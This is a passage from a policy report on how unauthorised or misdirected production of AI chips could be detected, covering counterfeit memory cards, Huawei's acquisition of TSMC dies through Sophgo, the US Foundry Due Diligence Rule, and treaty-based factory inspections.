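Huang then bought about ten more cards from small vendors in Shenzhen's electronics markets. At one stall he saw a family putting unbranded cards into Kingston packaging, and he persuaded them to sell him one. He dissolved the casings of several cards in nitric acid to compare the chips inside. The suspect card and the one from the stall had the same controller, the chip that manages the memory, and both had low serial numbers. The normal Kingston cards had Toshiba controllers and memory.

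This is good evidence that something was wrong with the batch, but much weaker evidence of a ghost shift. Huang had no witness, production log or count of unauthorised cards, and he did not identify the factory. An approved subcontractor could have made the cards with Kingston's permission and programmed them carelessly. Someone could also have slipped cards from elsewhere into the supply, although Huang bought his from a Kingston-approved distributor. Kingston's assurance that the cards were authentic supports the subcontractor explanation, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

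Huang wrote that he hesitated to call the cards fake, and he ended by questioning Kingston's choice of manufacturing partners. Engadget's *The surprisingly seedy side of microSD production* (2010) reported the ghost shift as his conclusion, a stronger claim than he made. Pham (2010), in *Bad memory card?*, pointed out that Huang had not explained how Kingston came to have the cards.

The case is also only partly relevant to foundries. Every Kingston card that Huang opened contained a memory die from SanDisk and Toshiba, which jointly owned the factory that made their dies. If there was a ghost shift, it probably happened where the cards were assembled, not where the wafers were made. The memory dies might have been in the wafer factory's records, perhaps as rejects. An overseer who counted only finished cards would have missed the whole batch, while one who tracked rejected dies until they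 were destroyed might have noticed that some had disappeared.

Huang was most suspicious of data that a more careful worker could have filled in properly. With a plausible date, high serial numbers and good dies, the cards might never have failed on the assembly line, and Huang would have had no reason to examine them.

### What a factory gains and what it risks

Overproduction is attractive because the customer has already paid for the design. The factory has the masks and a working line, so an extra chip costs it only materials, machine time, packaging and perhaps testing. A worker who takes rejected dies meant for disposal doesn't pay for the silicon.

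Skipping tests saves a little more. Huang calculated that a $1 million tester that lasts five years costs about $0.006 per second of use, so a 30-second test adds about 19 cents to the cost of a chip. On a memory card that sells for $4, that saving matters enough to give the people running a ghost shift a reason to let bad cards through.

Huang noticed that Kingston offered better prices than SanDisk or Samsung even though it bought its memory dies from others. He inferred that its profit margins must be very small, and thought this might explain how irregular cards got into its supply. Small margins are a motive for buying cheap cards without asking many questions, but they don't show that anyone at Kingston knew of unauthorised production.

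The main risk to a factory that overproduces is that its customers will leave. A designer that discovers extra chips can move its next product to a competitor, and other designers may follow. Suppose a foundry that makes AI chips could earn $20,000 on each of 1,000 extra chips, or $20 million in total, but would lose $2 billion in future profit if caught. Then even a 1 percent chance of being caught would cancel out the expected gain. These figures are invented, but a large foundry with a few very valuable customers would plausibly face a similar tradeoff.

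The threat of losing customers is less of a deterrent to a worker on a ghost shift, because he keeps the money and his employer bears the loss. A small assembler with many minor clients also has less to lose than a large foundry. If a state owns a foundry or promises to cover its losses, the threat may no longer deter it.

The threat of legal action seems to have been a weak deterrent in the years the Commerce Department studied. Only 11 of the 83 manufacturers had any legal costs from counterfeits. Among those that could have brought more cases, 89 percent said they could not find the culprits, and 22 percent did not want to make the problem public. They had reason to keep quiet, since a quarter of chipmakers said counterfeits had damaged their reputation. A designer that caught its own factory overproducing might likewise settle privately, leaving no public record.

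### How much the record can support

Nobody can estimate a rate of overproduction from a footnote about a few survey responses and a batch of suspicious memory cards. The evidence also comes from a different market. Most of the counterfeits that the Commerce Department's respondents encountered had a resale value between about $1 and $100, while an AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A designer has much more reason to keep track of AI chips, though a factory also has more to gain from each extra one.

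The lack of public cases is evidence against some kinds of overproduction. If a factory sold large numbers of extra chips on the open market, buyers would return some faulty ones to the designer. The designer's staff might then notice serial numbers they had never issued, or more returns than their sales could explain. Large-scale overproduction of expensive, carefully tracked chips would therefore be hard to hide for long in that market. This argument hardly applies to a small run, or to chips that a factory's owner or a government keeps for its own use.

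## Huawei's dies from TSMC, ordered through Sophgo

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, apparently obtained millions of AI chip dies from TSMC after US rules had barred TSMC from supplying it. Sophgo, a smaller Chinese chip designer, placed the orders in its own name, which misidentified the customer. The case involved far more silicon than any of the smuggling prosecutions, but TSMC seems to have made no more dies than Sophgo ordered.

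### From the 2020 cut-off to the penalty inquiry

TSMC made the main die of Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI processor from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2020 it also stopped Huawei's chip-design subsidiary from using American equipment through foreign foundries such as TSMC, according to *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

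Sophgo designs AI chips for jobs such as video analysis. The head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, reportedly co-founded it, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company and said it ordered wafers from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

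In October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had opened an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI processor. It traced the main die to N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's 7-nanometre manufacturing process. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC told the Commerce Department, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In its 2024 annual report, TSMC confirmed warning US and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted entity might have received one of its customers' chips.

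TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had never launched the 910B, although Chinese cloud companies had reportedly been receiving it since 2022. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips that were made with 7-nanometre or newer processes and could be used for AI.

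On 16 January 2025 the department added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo and a Singapore firm called PowerAir. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists the companies partly because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", but does not state that any of them had already diverted chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) had announced the listings a day earlier, along with a rule that makes foundries check such orders more closely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reports that TSMC dropped PowerAir as a customer early that year after an internal investigation.

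Two unnamed people told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the department's investigation (BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*). The department may fine a company up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions. It usually begins by sending a "proposed charging letter", which gives the company 30 days to respond, but at the time of the report it had taken no public action against TSMC. A week later, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), overstated the Reuters report by stating that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion.

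The department had evidently still not imposed such a fine on TSMC by February 2026. That month it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million, its second-highest penalty in a stand-alone case, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. It had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine for TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. The House committee still described the TSMC penalty as "potential" in its August 2026 letter.

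### How good the evidence is

No charge or court finding against Sophgo or TSMC appears to be public. The teardown links the Huawei processor to TSMC's factory, and unnamed sources link the die to the design that Sophgo ordered. An unnamed Taiwanese official also told the New York Times that the chips ended up with Huawei, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Sophgo's denial could be literally true if it sold the dies to an intermediary, but the company would still have to explain why it ordered a die that fits Huawei's processor.

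Tom's Hardware accepts that Huawei deceived TSMC but disputes which die it obtained. It says TSMC made more copies of the original Ascend 910 die in 2023 and 2024, while the 910B and its successor, the 910C, use dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC. But Tom's Hardware gives the original die's process as N7+, and TechInsights found a different process. Patel, Nishball and Xie also write that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained contained TSMC dies. So the evidence favours the usual account. If customers did receive the 910B in 2022, though, the first ones probably contained dies from another source, because Sophgo's orders came later.

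### How many dies, and at what price

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now has all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million dies and values the wafers at about $500 million. These sources may not disagree, since 2.9 million is also "more than 2 million".

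The $500 million figure has less support than it seems to. The House committee repeats it but cites SemiAnalysis in a footnote. The figure is also half of the $1 billion penalty, and the rule sets the penalty at twice the transaction value, so either number could have been derived from the other.

Dividing $500 million by 2.9 million gives about $172 per die. With 2 million dies, the price would be $250. One way to check these figures is to work out what they imply for the price of a wafer. CSIS gives the die's area as 665.61 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 such dies if none of the silicon went to waste. But rectangles do not fill a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the dies lost at the edge, where *r* is the wafer's radius and *A* is the die's area:

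dies per wafer ≈ π*r*² / *A* − 2π*r* / √(2*A*) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

CSIS also arrives at roughly 80 dies per wafer. If the estimates count every die on the wafers, TSMC charged about 80 × $172, or $13,800, per wafer. If they count only working dies, Sophgo must have bought more wafers for the same money, and each wafer cost less.

| Yield | Wafers needed for 2.9 million dies | Implied price per wafer | Implied price if there were 2 million dies |
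|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36,000 | $13,800 | $20,000 |
| 70% | 52,000 | $9,700 | $14,000 |
| 41.5% | 87,000 | $5,700 | $8,300 |

The lowest yield is CSIS's figure for the share of defect-free dies when Nvidia moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. The process should have improved by 2023, so the true yield was probably higher. The 70 percent row is only an illustration.

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so this check cannot confirm the $172, but it does show that the estimates are consistent with each other over a wide range of wafer prices. It also shows that an outsider who does not know the yield cannot tell whether 2.9 million working dies came from 36,000 wafers or more than twice as many.

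If $172 is about right, the largest possible fine is about $345 per die. An AI processor can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a penalty based on the foundry's price is small compared with the value of the finished chips. CSIS argues that TSMC needs to believe that supplying Huawei again would cost it vastly more than it could earn.

### Why it mattered that these were separate dies

The House committee describes the goods as unpackaged dies. The dies could not run an AI model until someone packaged them with high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's suppliers apparently did this in China. TechInsights' analysts thought the 910B's packaging was a Chinese copy of a TSMC method that mounts the logic die and the memory on a shared slice of silicon.

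Huawei could therefore collect dies first and turn them into processors later. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call this stock a "die bank" and say it kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast that it would ship 805,000 in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Each 910C contains two 910B dies, so the two years' shipments would use roughly 2 million dies, including some from SMIC. In September 2025, they expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

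Packaging also destroys some dies. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive it. SemiAnalysis estimated in April that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That estimate doesn't account for packaging losses, because those processors would use exactly 2.9 million dies. With a 25 percent loss, the dies meant for 910Cs would yield about 790,000 of them.

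The dies in CSIS's lower count would make 1 million 910Cs before losses and 750,000 after them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 in running trained models. By that measure, the 750,000 processors would match 450,000 H100s. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought the same number of advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The comparison favors Huawei, because DeepSeek reportedly considered Ascend chips unattractive for training models, and some of the smuggled chips may be faster than an H100. But it suggests that orders under one false name may have supplied China with computing power on a scale similar to two years of smuggling.

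If TSMC had been required to register each die after testing it, the registry would have listed Sophgo as the holder of millions of large AI dies. An inspector could then have asked Sophgo to show the dies or the products that contained them. A registry that began with finished packages would have had no record of these chips unless the packagers in China reported to it. Without those reports, the resulting 910Cs would have been unregistered AI chips, even though TSMC had counted every wafer.

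### Memory as the later limit

By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought that high-bandwidth memory, not logic dies, would limit Huawei's output. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between December 2024, when the US announced controls on this memory, and the deadline for full compliance. CSIS also reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than a year's supply, and that news of the planned controls had leaked in August 2024.

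Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's main maker of this kind of memory, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910Cs. They thought China could make more than 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited. They pointed out that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on memory, but not for more access to TSMC.

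The forecast date is questionable because 653,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each, would use about 5.2 million of the 13 million stacks. The memory would run out by the end of 2025 only if the 910Bs, failed packages and other companies' chips used most of the rest. The broader point holds whatever the date, because a die with no memory beside it is of little use for large AI models.

An overseer could therefore check Huawei's output against its memory purchases, but buyers can disguise those too. CSIS's sources thought Huawei might have bought some of its memory through shell companies. SemiAnalysis alleges that one supplier packaged memory with a cheap logic die, which made it legal to ship to China, and used deliberately weak solder that let Chinese companies remove the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this stopped after it exposed the practice.

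### What TSMC could have noticed

TSMC says in its annual report, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From* (2025), that its role as a foundry "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. Tom's Hardware likewise says that a foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it. According to the House committee, before 2025 a customer could simply lie about a chip's specifications.

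However, the design contained warning signs. Tom's Hardware points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors and would have been expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. Heim argues that the design was plainly for AI, and that TSMC therefore should not have made it for any company based in China, whatever the customer claimed about Huawei.

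Heim's objection matters because TSMC could see that a Chinese company wanted a very large AI die, even though Sophgo's name concealed Huawei's involvement. TSMC might have been unable to discover that involvement from the files. It had also made Huawei's first Ascend die until 2020, so its engineers could in principle have compared the two layouts. It is unclear whether they would have found a close match, since Huawei might have redesigned the die in the meantime.

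### The four questions

The dies were genuine. TSMC made them from what appear to be Huawei's own design files, and although Sophgo placed the order, Huawei had in effect hired TSMC. TSMC also recorded their production, because a foundry has to schedule and invoice the wafers it makes for a paying customer. The designer knew about the dies too, whether that means Sophgo, which claimed the design, or Huawei, which apparently owned it.

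These answers rule out overproduction and cloning, because the dies were part of a paid order and Huawei had good reason to want them made.

Technicians who opened a 910B could tell that TSMC had made the die. This revealed a problem only because the die was in a Huawei processor, and Huawei was not supposed to have newly made TSMC dies. If they had found the same die in a Sophgo product, it would have looked like an ordinary order from a permitted customer.

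### Whether the case needs a type of its own

Of the seven types, false documentation is the closest match to this case, because Sophgo apparently gave TSMC false information about whose chip it was ordering, and an order form counts as documentation. The false end-user statements in the Supermicro case were similar, but Supermicro's servers were a standard product that many customers could buy, whereas TSMC would not have made the Ascend dies without this order.

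The case still fits poorly under false documentation. A buyer can usually expose false documentation by comparing the papers with the part, but Sophgo's dies would probably have passed that check because they matched the design, process and quantity on the order. An investigator would have had to examine the customer instead, by asking who had paid for the design work and where Sophgo's products were.

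The electronics trade has little reason to add an eighth type of counterfeit for these dies, because they hardly fit its definition. Huawei received the chips it wanted, and nobody passed them off to a later buyer as something else. The Commerce Department's broader survey definition might cover them, but then working chips delivered to the company that designed them would count as counterfeit.

An overseer of AI chips has reason to treat production ordered under a false identity as a separate type. The overseer can check most false documents against an earlier, accurate record, but here the record was wrong from the first order, and a registry that copied it would have been wrong too. Even with a complete count of TSMC's dies, someone would still have had to find out whether Sophgo was the real customer.

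## The US rule that makes foundries check and report AI chip orders

Before 2025, a customer like Sophgo could mislead TSMC about a chip, and TSMC had few firm rules for checking the customer's claims. To change that, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in January of that year. Under this rule, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry must treat almost every advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless a company the government trusts vouches that it isn't one. Foundries must also report some of their sales to the government every quarter, which might seem useful for catching overproduction.

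### Which chips the rule presumes to be AI chips

US export controls define a restricted AI chip by how much it can compute. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip belongs to 3A090.a, the class the rule concerns, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in mm²) is at least 5.92. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

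A foundry can't easily check these figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that some contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the file. In guidance from October 2023, the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into something more powerful.

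The 2025 rule therefore relies on something the foundry already knows, the manufacturing process. It covers every logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, and any chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. A foundry or packager that wants to export such a chip, or transfer it within a country, must presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. This presumption also covers many phone processors, but a company that exports finished phones can ignore it because it binds only foundries and packagers.

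### Who can vouch for a chip

The rule originally gave foundries and packagers three ways to rebut the presumption. Each relies on a different company's word.

| Who vouches | What the company states | Main condition | Open to designers based in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The chip's performance is below the limits | The designer is "approved" or "authorized" | No |
| Foundry | The finished package passes a transistor test | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Until November 2026 |
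| Packager | The finished package passes the same test | The packager is on an approved list | Until November 2026 |

The original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. A committee of several government agencies considered each company's ownership, its compliance with export controls and its history of buying advanced chips. Other companies can apply, unless they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

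An authorized designer is one the government has not yet vetted in this way. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly US-allied countries, and it must agree to supply information for the quarterly reports. The bureau meant this status to be temporary. Under the 2025 text, a designer can hold it after 13 April 2026 only if it has applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after it applies.

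The list of 24 approved packagers includes specialists such as Amkor and ASE. It also includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, since they package chips as well as make wafers.

### The 30-billion-transistor test

A foundry or packager that vouches for a chip has to state roughly how many transistors the finished package contains. The rule lets it estimate the number on each die:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit in 1 mm² × die area in mm²

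It then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package, and the total must be below 30 billion. For a package without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text sets no higher limit for 2028, perhaps by oversight. It also sets none before 2027, so the limit is currently 30 billion whatever memory the package contains.

If a 7-nanometre process fits 90 million transistors into each mm², the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to 333 mm² of silicon. The die that Sophgo ordered, at about 666 mm², would count as 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Splitting it into two smaller dies wouldn't avoid the limit if both ended up in the same package. This estimate can be much too high, because a real design may not use all the density the process allows. In a borderline case, a foundry can use standard software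 to estimate the number from the design file.

The rule would have stopped Sophgo's order, or forced TSMC to apply for a licence, even if nobody had discovered Huawei's part in it. Sophgo could not have vouched for its own design because it is a Chinese company. TSMC shipped the dies unpackaged, so neither TSMC nor, apparently, any approved packager could have vouched for the finished chips.

The test is weaker for small chips. A die of 270 mm² with a TPP of 1,600 has a performance density of about 5.93, so it falls under 3A090.a. But at 90 million transistors per mm², it has about 24 billion transistors, well under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. This one would have only a tenth of an H100's TPP, but a buyer could still install large numbers of them in a data centre.

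### Doubts about the rule after May 2025

The presumption matters in practice only where exporting a 3A090.a chip requires a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued the same week. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement left unclear which parts of the rule remained valid.

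Older controls still restricted shipments to China. The doubt was about unpackaged dies that a foundry might send to unapproved designers in other countries, since some of those designers could be front companies. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised this in his 6 August 2026 letter to the department. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, but Moolenaar worried that some might decide it no longer applied, or use the uncertainty as a defence if they were later prosecuted.

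He suggested two remedies. The department could publish guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences, similar to the guidance it had issued on 31 May for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. Or it could formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for foundries and packagers into section 744.23 of the export regulations. He also asked for a briefing by the end of August on whether the department had found any chips diverted because a company had not followed the rule.

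### What changed in November 2026

The department chose the second option in its interim final rule on remote access to AI chips, in force since 19 November. According to the National Law Review, this rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement to section 744.23. A foundry or packager now needs a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

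The new rule also stops foundries and packagers from using their own statements to rebut the presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in certain countries. Sources differ on which countries. The National Law Review lists three country groups from the export regulations (D:1, D:4 and D:5) plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which cites the rule's preamble, mentions only the three groups. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, and D:1 and D:4 cover those that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns.

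Both accounts cover China, but they differ for a company such as a phone-chip designer in Singapore whose chips ASE packages. ASE could still vouch for the designer's chips under the narrower account, but not under the wider one. The wider account seems more likely to be right, because it is more detailed and the same rule treats the five extra countries as diversion risks. An earlier article in The Vanguard USA also describes the change as applying to designers in "licensed destinations", which would include those five countries.

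The rule also affects some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot become authorized. A foundry making advanced AI chips for an Israeli designer will therefore need a licence to deliver them unless the designer gets onto the approved list.

### Suspended orders and industry's objections

TSMC has reportedly halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtain US licences. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers will generally be limited to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which the presumption does not cover, and may not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations but did not confirm the suspensions.

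Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, either these chips passed the transistor test, which a small AI chip can do without anyone lying, or somebody vouched for them wrongly.

The suspensions reportedly go beyond AI chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, the Financial Times found that Samsung had also paused deliveries and that the pauses affected smartphone chips. The Vanguard USA cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was holding some shipments to designers outside China while it checked their compliance.

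Industry's main objection is that the rule covers too many chips. The 16 and 14 nanometre processes are about ten years old, and the chips made with them include parts for televisions and cars. A source told Nikkei that delays from the rule would hurt many start-ups in Asia. An industry insider told the Financial Times that US officials would probably approve licences for phone chips, but that licensing could hold up production.

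In the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified this broad approach by explaining that a foundry knows which process it uses and can confirm the transistor count with the packager, but gets information about performance largely from the customer. The Bureau also expected little disruption, because foundries earn the vast majority of their revenue from designers in places whose companies could continue without a licence. It estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year, but it assumed that foundries and packagers could still vouch for Chinese designs, so the number may now be much higher.

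The bureau also presents the rule as an answer to commenters who had asked for more detailed guidance. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) records that the chip industry had taken part in those earlier consultations. But asking for clear instructions does not mean asking for a presumption against every advanced chip, and the complaints from Asia are about the burden of that presumption. The department could reduce that burden by approving honest designers quickly, without relying on customers' claims again.

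### The quarterly report

The rule requires a foundry to report to the bureau every quarter on the 3A090.a chips it makes for authorized designers. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. Each one contains:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
- a completed questionnaire about the designer
- the name of each product, with its model number if known
- the quantity of each product that the foundry sold to the designer in that quarter

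The questionnaire has 21 yes-or-no questions meant to expose front companies. They include whether the designer lacks a website, whether its managers also work for a blacklisted company, and whether the order is too large for a company of its size. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before it goes ahead. These questions would have suited Sophgo, but a foundry would not fill in the form for it because a Chinese company can't be an authorized designer. They are more useful against a front company that is based in Taiwan or an allied country and conceals its Chinese owner.

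The Bureau of Industry and Security chose foundries to file the reports because only a few can make such chips, while the designers and packagers they deal with are much more numerous. The bureau expected the rule's reports and applications to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, enough time to fill in a form but hardly enough to investigate a company.

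The rule's wording might also let a designer that lies about its chip's performance keep its purchases out of the foundry's report. According to the rule's introduction, the report should give quantities for chips that fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to, but the regulation itself requires quantities only for chips "classified under" 3A090.a. If an authorized designer states that its chip is below the performance limits, the foundry could argue that it doesn't have to report a quantity for that chip.

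### What the report would show about overproduction

Suppose an authorized designer orders 1,000 wafers with 80 dies on each, and 70 percent of the dies work. The foundry has 56,000 good dies. It tells the designer that the yield was 60 percent, delivers 48,000 and keeps the other 8,000.

The foundry's quarterly report would correctly give the quantity sold to the designer as 48,000. The designer's records would show the same number, so a government official who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The report does not have to include the number of wafers started, the yield or the number of dies scrapped. An official who knew the number of wafers started could calculate that the foundry had made 80,000 dies, but would still need a reliable yield to know that 8,000 good ones were missing.

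If the foundry sold those 8,000 dies to someone else, the report would not include them, because it covers only sales to the designer. The foundry might be breaking export law, but the report would not show that. A foundry that kept the dies for its own use might not trigger the presumption, which applies when a company seeks to export or transfer a chip.

The reports are better suited to detecting suspicious orders than to detecting overproduction. An official might notice that an obscure designer had bought 500,000 large dies and ask which products they went into. Relying on the foundry makes sense in that case because it has no obvious reason to hide a customer's purchases if it doesn't know they are illegal. In a case of overproduction, the foundry is the suspect and would be reporting on itself. A foundry outside the reach of US enforcement might not report at all.

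### An extra run of Nvidia chips

The quarterly reports leave out approved designers. Nvidia and AMD, the dominant sellers of high-end AI chips, are approved, and so are Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which design AI chips for their own data centres. The reports therefore omit most of the chips a registry would be meant to track.

The reports may cover even less in future. Under the 2025 text, an authorized designer drops out of them once the government approves it. A designer that isn't approved within 180 days of applying loses its authorized status, and its foundry then needs licences. Unless the department extends that period, the reports will eventually cover only designers that applied recently.

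If a foundry secretly made 1,000 extra Nvidia GPUs, no quarterly report would include them. The bureau has reserved the power to require reports about approved designers, but Nvidia could report only the chips it knew about. For some shipments to the five countries, the November rule requires monthly reports that include the product and quantity, but a secretly made chip would appear there only if its exporter declared it.

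The extra GPUs might also fall outside the new licence requirement in section 744.23. The law firm Holland & Knight says that requirement depends on who designed the chip, and Nvidia would still be the designer of GPUs it had not ordered. Other rules would require a licence to send them to China, but the firm's description suggests that section 744.23 would not require one for other destinations merely because the production was unauthorized.

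The foundry's production system and memory makers' invoices would probably contain some trace of the GPUs, but the Foundry Due Diligence Rule does not give officials routine access to either. A designer or packager that applies for approval must agree to on-site reviews, but the department chose the companies on the original lists itself, and the reviews are meant to check compliance with export controls. To find the missing GPUs, an inspector would need to follow the wafers through the factory and account for every die.

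## Counting every die at the factory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would send international inspectors into chip factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it. The draft is still a useful test of whether an outsider could detect overproduction, because it would track AI chips from the moment a factory starts making them.

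### What the inspectors would watch

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs. Owners would have to keep any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used. Article VI is meant to ensure that every new AI chip goes to such a facility.

Inspectors would monitor the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. They would then follow the chips through sale, transfer and installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The coalition's executive council could also cap annual AI chip production so that no country could build up a large supply and then leave the treaty.

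Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The main exception is China, which is developing its own supply chain. If monitoring proved impossible, the coalition could ban the production of new AI chips.

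Other researchers also consider factory inspections practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible in under a year and lists inventory audits among the inspectors' tasks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspectors could check whether a plant has stayed under a production cap or made only authorized designs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres.

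Having few plants makes it easier to put an inspector in each one, but the inspector still has to count the dies correctly. Article VI leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written. It also doesn't settle whose inspectors would enter TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which is an awkward question for a coalition led by the United States and China.

### Methods from nuclear inspections

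Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains in more detail how inspectors could use techniques from nuclear treaties to verify a country's accounts of its AI chips. Baker's aim is to show that this could be done, not to propose a policy. The scheme covers several ways of obtaining secret chips.

| Source of secret chips | Checks |
|---|---|
| Declared machines whose output the plant under-reports | Instruments on the machines, monitoring of the plant's purchases, checks on shipments leaving the site |
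| Undeclared machines in a declared plant | Searches for the machines and for hidden rooms, plus the checks on purchases and shipments |
| An undeclared plant | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |
| Chips falsely reported as destroyed | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction, or storage until the chips are obsolete |

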